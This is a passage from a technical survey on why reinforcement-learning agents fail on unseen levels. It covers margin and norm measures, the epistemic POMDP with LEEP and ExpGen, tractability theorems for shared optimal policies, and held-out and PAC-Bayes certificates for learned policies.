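They also trained multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks without convolutions, on images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. Each image became a list of 3,072 numbers, and a saw's pixels could appear anywhere in that list. Larger MLPs scored higher on new levels. However, these agents trained on an unlimited supply of levels, where training and test scores should be almost equal. The experiment is good evidence that larger networks learn CoinRun better, but it provides little evidence about whether they have a smaller generalisation gap.

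### Margins between actions

In classification, margins divided by a suitable norm can help predict the gap. Song and colleagues tried the same approach with the MLP policies. The margin of an action is its score minus the highest score among the other actions, taken before the network converts the scores into probabilities. They collected states and actions while the agent played and divided each margin by

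R_π ‖S‖₂ / n,

where S contains the n observed states and R_π is a measure of the network's norm. They compared three choices of R_π:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Spectral-L1 | Πᵢ‖Wᵢ‖_σ × [Σᵢ(‖Wᵢ‖₁/‖Wᵢ‖_σ)^(2/3)]^(3/2) |
| Distance | √(Σᵢ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖_F²) |
| Spectral-Frobenius | √(ln d × Πᵢ‖Wᵢ‖_σ² × Σᵢ‖Wᵢ − Wᵢ⁰‖_F²/‖Wᵢ‖_σ²) |

Here Wᵢ is the weight matrix of layer i, Wᵢ⁰ is its starting value, d is the number of layers and ‖Wᵢ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The spectral-L1 measure comes from the first version of the bound by Bartlett and colleagues, and the spectral-Frobenius measure comes from the bound by Neyshabur and colleagues. The distance measure depends only on how far the weights have moved from their starting values, not on how the layers multiply.

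The raw norms generally kept growing after the agents had stopped improving. The conversion to probabilities does not penalise ever larger scores, so the weights can grow while the policy barely changes. Dividing the margins by the norms corrected for this, and the distribution of the normalised margins stabilised. Up to this point, the results resembled those for classifiers.

The average normalised margin fell steadily as the networks grew, even though the larger networks played better. In classification, smaller normalised margins are a sign of worse generalisation, so the measure wrongly suggested that the larger networks would generalise worse. Suppose a larger network raises the typical margin from 8 to 10 but multiplies its norm measure by ten. The normalised margin, which is the margin divided by the norm measure, then falls by a factor of eight. Song and colleagues conclude that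 the norm measures dominate this ratio and are too loose for these policies.

A better norm would not remove every difficulty, because an agent can be confident in an action that leads to a low return. A classifier's margin is negative when the classifier is wrong. A policy has no list of correct actions, so its margin is calculated from the action the agent took, and an agent that confidently runs into a saw gets a large positive margin.

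Returns also depend on some decisions far more than others. One bad jump can end a CoinRun episode after hundreds of good choices, but it hardly affects the average margin. Conversely, if two buttons do the same thing and tie for the top score, the margin is zero even when the agent always moves correctly.

Song and colleagues expect margins to track return more closely when small changes in the state and action lead to small changes in the next state. They note that CoinRun has no well-defined distance between successive states. The margin plots probably come from the MLPs trained on unlimited levels, in which case there was also almost no generalisation gap to predict. In these plots, normalised margins fail to rank networks by how well they play, but testing directly whether margins predict the gap would require agents trained on a limited set of levels.

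### Later results for linear policies

*Invariant Policy Optimization* (Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar, 2020) repeated the LQR experiment with 1,000 noise dimensions and a state of 20 numbers. It compared a single-layer policy, a two-layer policy and the paper's own method, IPO. IPO trains one policy per level and averages them, and each policy learns to improve the averaged policy on its own level. The table gives costs on new levels, averaged over ten runs. An oracle that sees the true state has a cost of 32.1.

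| Training levels | One layer | Two layers | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7 | 86.2 | 78.8 |
| 5 | 78.6 | 64.5 | 52.3 |
| 10 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 43.2 |

The second layer helped every time, which supports the original finding. It removed 18 per cent of the excess cost over the oracle with two training levels and 47 per cent with ten, but even with ten, the two-layer policy's cost was 60 per cent higher than the oracle's. IPO did better in all three rows, although the two-layer policy beat it when there were only 100 noise dimensions.

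The results also roughly support the square-root relationship. With five training levels, increasing the noise from 100 to 2,000 dimensions multiplied the single-layer policy's excess cost by 4.4, close to √20 ≈ 4.5. The increase from 500 to 2,000 dimensions fit less well, multiplying the excess cost by 1.6 instead of the expected 2.

*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Machado and colleagues, 2021) made the problem harder by shrinking the signal to a tenth of its size. It used two training levels and averaged results over 100 runs. With 1,000 noise dimensions, the two-layer policy solved the training levels, but its cost on new levels was 24.9 higher than the oracle's. The difference was only 0.03 for a method that trained the network to give matching features to observations from different levels when the best present and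 future actions were the same.

The one-step example shows why a weak signal is harmful. If the signal is 0.1s and there are two training levels, gradient descent from zero finds a policy that takes only 2 per cent of its action from the signal. Its cost on a new level is 0.48, barely below the 0.5 for never acting. Its norm is 1.4, whereas the perfect policy has a norm of 10. A preference for small norms therefore favours the noise even more strongly than it does when the signal is stronger, so more implicit regularisation of this kind may not help.

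The bias of gradient descent also depends on the system that the policy controls. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) proves that how well LQR policies perform from starting states not used in training depends on how much the system explores when it starts from the training states. Experiments with non-linear systems and neural networks gave similar results. Two policies with the same architecture and training algorithm can therefore generalise differently because their training states led to different experience, as in the earlier grid example.

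### Network size since 2023

Larger networks have continued to do well on Procgen. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, used more convolutional filters per layer, gave the network several recent frames as input and let the filters extend across those frames. Together, these changes cut the optimality gap, the average shortfall from a target score, from 0.58 to 0.36. The optimality gap does not measure the same thing as the generalisation gap, and the combined result does not isolate the effect of network size.

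*On Double Descent in Reinforcement Learning with LSTD and Random Features* (Brellmann, Berthier and colleagues, 2023) gives a theoretical reason not to expect performance to improve steadily with model size. It analyses a method that learns to predict returns. Performance dropped suddenly when the number of weights was about equal to the number of states the agent had visited, then recovered in larger models. This pattern, called double descent, also occurs in classification. A measure that always rises or always falls with the number of weights cannot match this pattern.

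Veselý, Todorov and Sabatelli (2025), in *On The Presence of Double-Descent in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report preliminary evidence of double descent during the training of deep networks, in which generalisation improves, worsens and then improves again. The second improvement coincided with a lasting fall in the policy's entropy, which they interpret as a sign of implicit regularisation. However, entropy can be misleading when some actions are duplicates, as in Procgen.

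### Measures that do not use norms

A more successful measure is the mutual information between a network's features and the identity of the training level, or how much the features reduce uncertainty about which level the agent is playing. *DRED* (Garcin, Doran and colleagues, 2024) estimated this for a PPO network by training a linear classifier to guess the level from the features. With ordinary training on 200 Procgen levels, the classifier was right 49 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for random guessing.

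Across all the games and level-selection rules tested, this information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. The rank correlation was 0.5, so the measure put about three-quarters of the pairs in the right order. Computing it requires no held-out levels. The experiments did not vary the depth or width of the network, so they do not show whether the measure would succeed where the norms failed. The earlier comparison of level-selection rules showed that a low value does not guarantee good play.

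*The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)* (2022) found no relationship, for PPO agents, between performance and an estimate of how much information the features contain about the environment's underlying factors. This seems to conflict with the result from Garcin, Doran and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. An agent may need to know an object's position or mass to act well, but it seldom needs to know which training level it is in. A measure that combines both kinds of information could easily miss the relationship that Garcin's team found.

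Researchers have also extended the study of flatness from classifiers to policies. A solution is flat if small changes to its weights hardly affect performance, the opposite of the sharpness in the earlier comparison of classifiers. According to *Flat-RLVR* (2026), Lee and Yoon found in 2025 that policies with a flatter reward are more robust to uncertainty in actions, states and rewards. This robustness can differ from performance on held-out levels. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both flat and sharp models could generalise perfectly in its synthetic tasks, which is a reason for caution about using flatness to predict generalisation.

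## Why optimal play on every training level is not enough

The previous section's tests all concerned trained policies, but an agent can fail on new levels for reasons other than its network or training algorithm. Two obstacles would remain even if an algorithm could find the best policy for any training level exactly and store it in a table. First, the agent may not know enough about a new level to tell which action is best. Second, levels can be very similar, and even share an optimal policy, while an algorithm still has no practical way to find that policy.

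### Guessing the same picture repeatedly

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates the first obstacle with a task that differs from ordinary classification only in letting the agent guess again after a mistake. The agent receives a picture of a garment and has to name which of ten kinds it shows. A correct guess earns 0 and ends the episode. A wrong guess loses 1 point, and the agent guesses again about the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

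An agent was trained to label 10,000 pictures with an algorithm that learns the value of each guess. The best policy on the training pictures gives each one its correct label immediately, so the agent learned one fixed label per picture. On a new picture, it was either right at once or repeated the same wrong label until time ran out.

Two variants did better on new pictures, although their training performance was the same. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess, and the other tried the labels from most to least likely without repeating any. If, for example, the first guess is wrong on 10 per cent of new pictures, an agent that keeps repeating it loses an average of 2 points per picture. Guessing at random loses about 0.9, and working down the list loses between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on how far down the correct label is.

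Here the picture determines the label, unlike in Biedenkapp's hidden-bit example, where the observation lacked information the agent needed. A single policy is optimal for every picture, so the task satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. The agent is uncertain only because it did not learn from 10,000 examples how to classify every new picture correctly.

### Two buttons and ten tries

A smaller example shows how much this uncertainty matters. An agent has ten tries at a new level with two buttons, only one of which opens a door. From its training, the agent can judge only that there is a 0.6 probability that the left button opens the door and a 0.4 probability that the right one does.

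| Policy | Opens the door on the first try | Opens it within ten tries | Average number of wrong presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press left | 60% | 60% | 4.0 |
| Press at random, left 60% of the time | 52% | 99.8% | 1.0 |
| Press left, then right if that fails | 60% | 100% | 0.4 |

The random policy fails only if it presses the wrong button ten times in a row, which has probability 0.6 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.4 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.0025. The policy in the last row needs memory, because the screen looks the same after a failed press.

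A classification loss measures only the first guess. By that measure, always pressing left does better than pressing at random and as well as the policy with memory, even though it fails 160 times as often as random pressing over ten tries.

Ghosh and colleagues derive the best policies for any number of labels. With memory, the agent should try them in order of probability. Without memory, if label y is correct with probability p(y) and the policy picks it with probability π(y), the average number of wrong guesses with no time limit is

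Σ p(y) (1/π(y) − 1),

which is smallest when π(y) is proportional to √p(y). For the two buttons, this means pressing left about 55 per cent of the time.

Random actions can therefore help on new levels without reflecting any extra skill. This may partly explain why the Miner policies that Keshari tested scored about five times as much as random play when they sampled actions, but less than random play when they chose actions greedily.

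### A new level as a partially observed problem

Ghosh and colleagues generalise the example by considering every environment that is consistent with what the agent saw in training. In the picture task, each of these environments has a different rule for labelling pictures, and all the rules agree on the training set. Each environment has a probability, given the training data and the agent's prior beliefs. A test episode is then equivalent to a game in which one environment is drawn at random with these probabilities, and the agent has to play without knowing which.

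This game is called the epistemic POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that determines what happens next, and "epistemic" refers to uncertainty from limited knowledge. If the prior beliefs are accurate, a policy's expected return in this game equals its expected return at test time, so the best policy for the game is also the best one for generalisation. That policy generally needs memory, and the best policy without memory may have to act at random.

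The policy that does best on new levels may behave in ways that are never optimal in training. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can read a map or look through the windows of the enclosures. Looking through the windows works 95 per cent of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5 per cent of new maps, looking through the windows works better in new zoos.

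Combining the best policies for the candidate environments does not solve the problem either. Suppose two candidates are equally likely and the agent has three actions. Action A earns 1 in the first candidate and −2 in the second, action B does the reverse, and waiting always earns 0. The best policy is to always use A in the first candidate and B in the second. A memoryless policy loses 0.5 on average each time it uses A or B, so it should always wait. An agent with memory should try A once, losing 0.5 on average, and then earn 1 at every later step because the result tells it which candidate it is in.

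Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere can fail too. Suppose a maze has 20 forks in a row, and the exit lies either at the end of all the left turns or at the end of all the right turns. A wrong route leads back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a side at random at the first fork and then keeps turning that way, so each attempt succeeds half the time. If it also turns the wrong way with probability 0.1 at each later fork, only 7 per cent of attempts succeed. A general entropy bonus encourages randomness at all 20 forks, although it helps only at the first and hurts at the rest.

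### LEEP

The full set of candidate environments is too large to compute for a video game. Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with LEEP, an algorithm that uses PPO to train four policies, each on its own random selection of the training levels. The levels are drawn with replacement, so the selections overlap but differ. The agent's final policy gives each action the highest probability it has under any of the four policies, then rescales these values to sum to 1. If all four policies give the same action probability 1, the agent takes it. If two give probability 1 to "left" and two to "right", the agent chooses between them with equal probability.

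Training also penalises each policy for differing from the combined policy. This discourages the policy from learning behaviour that works only on its own selection of levels.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games with 200 training levels and five runs per game. On new levels, it beat PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and matched it in BigFish, with a smaller generalisation gap in all four. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided this decline. Training the four policies without the penalty helped less, so the benefit did not come only from having several networks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies are a crude substitute for all the candidates.

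### Exploration at test time

Memory lets an agent use what it discovers about a new level, but training may not teach it to do so. In *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes in which it could see only its own position. It solved 85 per cent of the training mazes but did about as well as a random policy on new ones. The agent had no backgrounds or wall patterns to memorise, so it used its memory to recognise each training maze from its own movements, then followed the route it had learned for that maze.

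The same team found that exploration carries over to new levels better than reward-seeking does. They trained an agent with memory, giving it more reward for reaching situations that looked different from those earlier in the episode and nothing for winning. In Maze, with 200 training levels, its score on this exploration reward was 1.7 per cent lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with a drop of 38.8 per cent for an agent trained on the game's own reward. The 1.7 per cent figure may be optimistic, because a separate comparison of settings in the same paper shows drops of 8 to 20 per cent. The researchers suggest that exploration is harder to memorise because it does not depend on where the reward is, but they do not offer a full explanation.

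Their algorithm, ExpGen, combines this explorer with ten reward-seeking networks. At each step, if enough of the ten networks choose the same action, ExpGen takes it. Otherwise the explorer chooses the actions for a few steps, which may reach a place where enough of the networks agree. The table shows average returns on new levels after training on 200 levels.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen | ExpGen with IDAAC |
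|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 9.5 | 8.0 | 9.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen solved 83 per cent of new levels in Maze and 74 per cent in Heist, two games in which even the much newer HYPER++ agent did badly on new levels. It also narrowed the gap between training and test returns from 3.5 to 1.3 in Maze and from 3.7 to 2.0 in Heist. In BigFish and Plunder, where changes in appearance seem to matter more, IDAAC's method of removing misleading features helped far more than ExpGen did. No method did well in Dodgeball.

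LEEP's low scores in the table partly conflict with the original results. In Dodgeball, the difference may come from training time, since LEEP divides its training experience among four policies. After 50 million steps instead of 25 million, it beat PPO 4.6 to 3.7 in that game. In Miner it still scored only 0.8, so training time does not explain the whole conflict.

The quality of exploration matters. Replacing the trained explorer with random actions in Maze reduced the return from 8.2 to 6.2. PPO with memory but no explorer scored 5.4, slightly below ordinary PPO.

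For each game, Zisselman and colleagues chose how many networks had to agree, requiring six in Maze and eight in Heist. In five other games they required only one, a condition that is always met, so the explorer never took over. Test-time exploration is therefore a remedy for particular games. It is also risky where one wrong action can cause serious harm, and the researchers suggest using a second set of networks to check that exploratory actions are safe.

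### Demonstrators who have to search

An agent can also learn to explore by copying people. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025) asked people to play Maze and Heist while seeing only the area around the character. A network with a memory learned to imitate these players, but it received the full image. A second network copied people who could see everything.

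Both networks did well on the 200 training levels. On new levels, the one that copied the restricted players kept improving during training, while the other's score fell slightly. The restricted players took longer routes in Maze, an average of 52 steps compared with 29, so their recordings contained more data. A further test in Maze equalised the total number of steps by giving the other network more than twice as many recordings, but it still overfitted.

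The effect was larger with a robot arm that had to fit pegs into holes. After demonstrations with two shapes, the robot inserted two unfamiliar shapes 20 and 17 per cent of the time. When software hid the hole from the demonstrators, the figures were 100 and 96 per cent. Hiding too much was harmful. With heavy noise on the image, the demonstrators succeeded only 58 per cent of the time, and the robot 21 and 54 per cent.

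These results support Song's recommendation to add imperfect routes to an imitator's examples. They do not show whether searching or recovering from mistakes matters more, because the restricted demonstrators did both. One term in the accompanying theory is proportional to √(I/m), where I measures how much the demonstrator's decisions reveal about the specific task and m is the number of tasks demonstrated. Halving I reduces this term as much as doubling m, but another term grows if the restriction makes the demonstrator choose worse actions.

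Other recent work gives agents better ways to use what they discover during an episode. *METTA* (2026) trains a memory that keeps adapting at test time. On simulated robot tasks from families absent from training, its success rate was up to about 40 percentage points higher than that of competing methods. This tests generalisation to changed tasks rather than to held-out levels. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) applies the epistemic POMDP to learning from a fixed dataset, and notes that exploring at test time takes steps the agent could have used to earn reward.

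Researchers have also applied this argument to language models. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a search with four equally likely answers. A fixed policy that ignores feedback finds the right answer a quarter of the time, while a policy that eliminates wrong answers always finds it. *Learning to Explore* (2026) trains language-model agents to try candidate actions when they are uncertain, and attributes their success in unfamiliar applications mainly to this exploration and memory.

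### Weak and Strong Proximity

The second obstacle concerns how similar levels have to be. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) study levels that share the same states and actions. Each episode lasts H steps and has a total reward of at most 1. They measure similarity by how much levels differ for any state and action, with the reward differing by at most ξ_r and the probability of any outcome by at most ξ_tr.

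A classical result, the simulation lemma, then guarantees that a policy's expected return differs between two levels by at most

(ξ_r + ξ_tr) H.

Suppose the levels have a horizon of H = 100 and identical transitions. If their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's return differs by at most 0.01 between levels, so a policy that is good on one level is good on all of them. If the rewards differ by up to 0.03, the limit is 3, which guarantees nothing because returns cannot exceed 1.

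Malik and colleagues ask whether generalisation is still practical beyond that point if the levels also share a good policy. They define two versions of this condition:

- Weak Proximity requires similar rewards and transitions, and one deterministic policy whose return from the starting state is within α of the best possible on every level.
- Strong Proximity requires the same similarity, and one deterministic policy that is within α of the best possible from every state on every level.

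When α = 0, Weak Proximity means that the levels share an optimal policy, much as the principle of unchanged optimality requires. Malik and colleagues prove that the number of states an algorithm has to examine still grows exponentially with H in the worst case, even if it can solve each individual level efficiently.

### A tree with one shared path

The hard case in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* is a tree in which the agent turns left or right at every step. One hidden endpoint is the same on every level, and the path to it gives a total reward of 1, spread out in small amounts. Halfway down, the tree has split into very many branches, only one of which leads to the hidden endpoint. Every other branch contains a decoy path that also gives a total reward of 1, but the decoy endpoints differ between levels.

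The levels satisfy Weak Proximity with α = 0. Their transitions are identical, their rewards differ by at most one instalment (about 0.03 for H = 100 in one version), and the path to the hidden endpoint is optimal on all of them. Each level is also fairly easy to solve, because the algorithm can pick any branch, search a limited number of states for the first instalment, and then follow the rest to the end.

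But the path it finds is almost certainly a decoy. Following it earns a perfect return of 1 on the training level but an average of at most 2/H, or 0.02, over all levels. The generalisation gap is then at least 0.98, even though the example involves no neural network and no failure to optimise.

More training levels do not remove the difficulty. Two are enough in principle to identify the shared path, because their decoys differ and only that path gives the full reward on both. But the path is hard to find, because every wrong branch looks as promising as the right one. The theorem therefore holds even if the algorithm can draw unlimited new levels and start from any state.

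Malik and colleagues state that the search takes on the order of 2^H steps with two actions and enough features to describe each state. Their construction seems to support only about 2^(H/2), because an algorithm can test one branch quickly by comparing its rewarded endpoint on two levels. For H = 100, that is still more than 500 trillion branches.

Strong Proximity rules out this tree because no single policy is optimal from every state. Inside a wrong branch, the best action leads towards the decoy, which differs between levels.

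Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that uses the stronger condition. At each step it samples n levels, estimates the best return still possible after each action on each level, and chooses the action with the highest average. In the tree, these averages would not help at first, because a return of 1 is still possible after either turn on every level. Under Strong Proximity, some action is nearly optimal on every level, so the algorithm can use the average to find a good one.

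The algorithm comes within ε of the best average return, apart from an error of 3αH and a similar term for errors in the estimates, if

n = (H²/ε²) ln(2H|A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of actions and δ is the probability of failure. For H = 100, ε = 0.1, two actions and δ = 0.05, n is about 9 million levels at each step. The cost grows only polynomially, but it is far above the 200 levels of Procgen's easy protocol. The error 3αH also exceeds the maximum return of 1 unless α is below about 0.003.

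### Worst cases and typical games

The negative theorem shows that at least one family of levels is intractable, not that most are. In the tree, the designer hides the endpoint at random and uses state descriptions that reveal nothing about the rewards. In CoinRun, by contrast, the image shows where the next saw is and the coin is always at the far right, so an agent can learn rules that apply to obstacles it has never seen. This is consistent with the earlier CoinRun experiments, where training on a few thousand levels nearly closed IMPALA-CNN's generalisation gap.

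The positive theorem does not cover these games either. It requires all levels to share the same states and deterministic transitions, but a wall in one Procgen maze may be a corridor in another. Malik and colleagues suggest that a description of the levels could make them comparable, for example by translating different countries' traffic signs into their meanings. But an agent would usually have to learn such a description, and their negative result implies that learning it can be intractable too.

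The theorem rules out a general guarantee based only on similar rewards, similar transitions and a shared optimal policy. Any guarantee for CoinRun or Maze has to use something more specific, such as how the observations relate to good actions or which policy the training algorithm produces when several fit the training levels equally well.

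## Guarantees that do hold for learned policies

A trained policy is easy to certify, even when finding a policy that works on every level is intractable. The simplest guarantee applies to any game, network or training algorithm.

### Testing on fresh levels

An experimenter finishes training, fixes the policy and its rule for picking actions, and only then draws n new levels from the generator and plays one episode on each. The policy cannot depend on these levels, so Hoeffding's inequality applies. Only one direction matters, since nobody minds if a policy is better than its test score. If returns lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

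expected return ≥ average test return − √(ln(1/δ)/2n).

With 1,000 test levels and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.039. A CoinRun agent that reaches the coin on 90 per cent of the test levels therefore reaches it on at least 86.1 per cent of all the levels the generator can produce. With 100 test levels, the term is 0.12.

A sharper inequality helps when a policy nearly always succeeds or nearly always fails. It measures the difference between an observed rate p and a true rate q by

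kl(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)),

and guarantees that this is at most ln(1/δ)/n whenever the true failure rate q is above the observed one. If an agent fails on 2.2 per cent of 1,000 levels, Hoeffding's inequality limits its true failure rate to 6.1 per cent and the sharper one to 3.5 per cent.

The certificate covers the average return of one policy, with one action rule, on one generator's levels. Together with the training return, it also gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap. An agent that scores 0.98 on its training levels and 0.90 on 1,000 new ones has a gap of at most about 0.12. The agent may still fail every time on some rare kind of level.

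The test levels are fresh only if the policy did not influence which levels were chosen and the levels were not used to train or select the policy. If the experimenter picks the best of 20 checkpoints on the same 1,000 levels, the union bound raises the margin of error from 0.039 to 0.055. The increase is small, but the bound covers only a list of checkpoints fixed in advance, not further training guided by the test scores.

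None of this explains why a policy generalises. The error of 0.039 is the same for an agent that has memorised its training levels and one that has learned the game, and only the test score distinguishes them. The inequality also can't predict how a policy would perform with a larger network or training set. Testing also uses up levels that could have gone into training, which hardly matters when a generator can make more but can be expensive when each level is a real building or object.

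### PAC-Bayes bounds for policies

A PAC-Bayes bound uses the same levels for training and for the guarantee. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) adapts it to robots that must work in new environments. An environment here is a whole obstacle course or an object to grasp, so it corresponds to a level.

The designer first chooses a distribution P₀ over policies, called the prior, without looking at the training levels. Training then produces a second distribution P, the posterior, which can depend on those levels in any way. (Despite the name, it need not follow Bayes' rule.) To use the result, the robot draws a policy from P. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ every posterior satisfies

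expected cost ≤ average training cost + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N ),

where N is the number of training levels. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖P₀) is the average of ln(P/P₀) over policies drawn from P, and it measures how far training has moved the distribution.

Suppose the prior gives 50 policies equal probability. A posterior that always uses the best one has a divergence of ln 50 ≈ 3.9, the same logarithm that appears in the union bound for 50 policies. A posterior spread evenly over the best ten has a divergence of ln 5 ≈ 1.6. The designer can therefore accept a slightly higher training cost in return for a smaller penalty, and Majumdar and colleagues train by minimising the sum of the two.

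They tested this with a simulated vehicle that drives at a fixed speed among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders. The vehicle measures distances along 20 rays and steers away from nearby obstacles. The 50 policies differ in how strongly they respond to obstacles in each direction. The cost is 1 if the vehicle hits something within 100 time steps and 0 otherwise. For the final certificate they used the sharper kl form of the bound. This makes a large difference at N = 100, because the penalty in the simpler formula is 0.195 even if the posterior equals the prior.

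The table gives collision rates in per cent, with bounds at 99 per cent confidence. The true rate comes from 100,000 further courses. The held-out column, calculated for comparison, shows the bound the sharper inequality would give if the researchers had kept half the courses for testing and the vehicle had collided on them at its true rate.

| Courses available | PAC-Bayes bound | Limit from a held-out half | True rate |
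|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8 | 25.5 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 8.8 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 9.5 | 8.3 |

With 100 courses, PAC-Bayes gives a clearly better guarantee than splitting the data, but the difference disappears by 10,000. PAC-Bayes is therefore most useful when levels are scarce, provided that the prior already contains good policies.

Majumdar and colleagues also certified a neural network that chooses where a robot arm should grip an object. The network reuses image features learned from photographs, and training adjusts only its last three layers. With 2,000 training objects, the guaranteed success rate on new objects was 70.6 per cent. For a small drone, training on 1,000 simulated courses gave a guaranteed success rate of 88.6 per cent, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real flights. The theorem covers only courses drawn from the same distribution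 as the simulated ones, so the real flights are separate evidence.

For a network trained from scratch on 200 levels, the penalty is much harder to keep small. A common choice is to add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to the starting weights for the prior and to the trained weights for the posterior. The divergence is then d²/(2σ²), where d is the distance training moved the weights. A penalty of 0.3 at 95 per cent confidence allows a divergence of about 30, so σ has to be at least d/7.7. Across 600,000 weights, the agent would have to keep playing well under a noise vector about 100 times as long as d. Giving each weight its own noise level relaxes this requirement, because only some weights need to be precise.

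The PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues depends on the product of the layers' norms because it covers the trained network itself. Majumdar and colleagues accept a guarantee for a randomly drawn policy and measure its loss by running it. For a small continuous family of steering policies, they drew 30,000 policies from the posterior and allowed for the remaining sampling error in the bound. This method avoids the norms, and it also works for a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact with an obstacle, where no finite Lipschitz constant exists.

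An extension of the guarantee covers some changes of generator. It adds a term for the divergence between the new distribution of levels and the old one, and the designer has to set an upper limit on that divergence in advance. In one test with 5,000 training courses, where the new courses had larger obstacles on average, the guaranteed success rate was 80.3 per cent and the true rate was about 91.8 per cent. But the extension guarantees nothing if the new distribution includes levels that the old generator never produces, like the human-designed Frogs level with a river in its starting row, because the divergence is then infinite.

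### Certificates for new episodes in one environment

Held-out tests and the bound for robots treat each episode as one sample. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) try to get more information from each episode by using its individual steps. Consecutive steps are not independent, so the usual inequalities do not apply.

The states an agent visits under a fixed policy form a Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The mixing time τ is roughly the number of steps after which the distribution of states is almost the same wherever the chain started. A long episode contains a lot of information only if the chain mixes quickly, because steps far apart are then nearly independent.

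The proof starts from how much one recorded reward can change the average return over T episodes. A reward at step h, counting from 0, changes it by at most γ^h R/T, where R is the largest possible reward per step. An existing inequality for Markov chains turns these limits into a bound on the error for one policy, and the PAC-Bayes argument extends it to a learned distribution. For long episodes, the revised version of the paper guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that

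expected return ≥ average return − √( (τR²/(T(1 − γ²))) × (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(√2/δ)) ).

The returns here are discounted and averaged over policies drawn from P. With 100 episodes, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and an illustrative divergence of 10, the largest possible return is about 100 in units of R. In the same units, the penalty is 8 for τ = 10, 25 for τ = 100 and 80 for τ = 1,000. Counting each episode as one sample would give a penalty of about 25 for any mixing time, apart from small differences in the logarithms. Using individual steps therefore gives a smaller penalty only if τ is below about 100.

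Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning depended much more heavily on the discount factor. Zitouni and colleagues calculate that one of them needed more than R⁴/(1 − γ)⁴ time steps to be informative, which is 100 million for γ = 0.99 and R = 1.

The PB-SAC algorithm computes the certificate while the agent is learning. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method for continuous actions such as the forces in a robot's joints. Ordinary SAC training updates the centre of the posterior. Every 20,000 steps, the program collects 100 new episodes of up to 500 steps, estimates the mixing time and adjusts the posterior to improve the bound. It then calculates the certificate on episodes not used for that adjustment. The prior also moves gradually towards the posterior, which keeps the divergence between them from growing too large. Moving the prior does not in itself invalidate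 a certificate, as long as the prior is fixed before the new episodes begin.

After each adjustment, the network that predicts returns no longer matches the new policies, so PB-SAC freezes the policy for a while and retrains the network on many policies drawn from the posterior. Without this pause, bad predictions could destabilise further learning.

Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d. They plot the certified returns but do not list the values. In HalfCheetah, the certificate became informative within 100,000 steps and tightened as the agent improved. The certificate for Hopper improved more slowly, and the one for Ant became more conservative when performance temporarily fell. PB-SAC learned about as well as SAC or better, although it finished slightly behind in Ant.

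The certificates depend on a mixing time that nobody knows exactly. PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between rewards fades, then uses the larger of this estimate and a cautious initial value. An overestimate only loosens the bound, but an underestimate can make it invalid. Rewards can become uncorrelated while the robot's full state still depends on where it started, so a fading correlation does not prove that the chain has mixed. The theorem also assumes that rewards stay within their limits after the program reweights them to account for differences between policies. Each certificate holds with 90 per cent confidence, so up to five of the 50 certificates in a million-step run could be wrong on average.

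The guarantee covers new episodes from the environment in which the agent trained, but not new levels. If the level were made part of the state and a new one drawn for each episode, the penalty in the example would exceed the largest possible return. A CoinRun agent stays in the same level until the episode ends, so the mixing time would be at least the episode's length. The paper's definition multiplies that length by at least 4, so for 500-step episodes τ would be 2,000 and the penalty would be 113.

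### Compressed updates to language models

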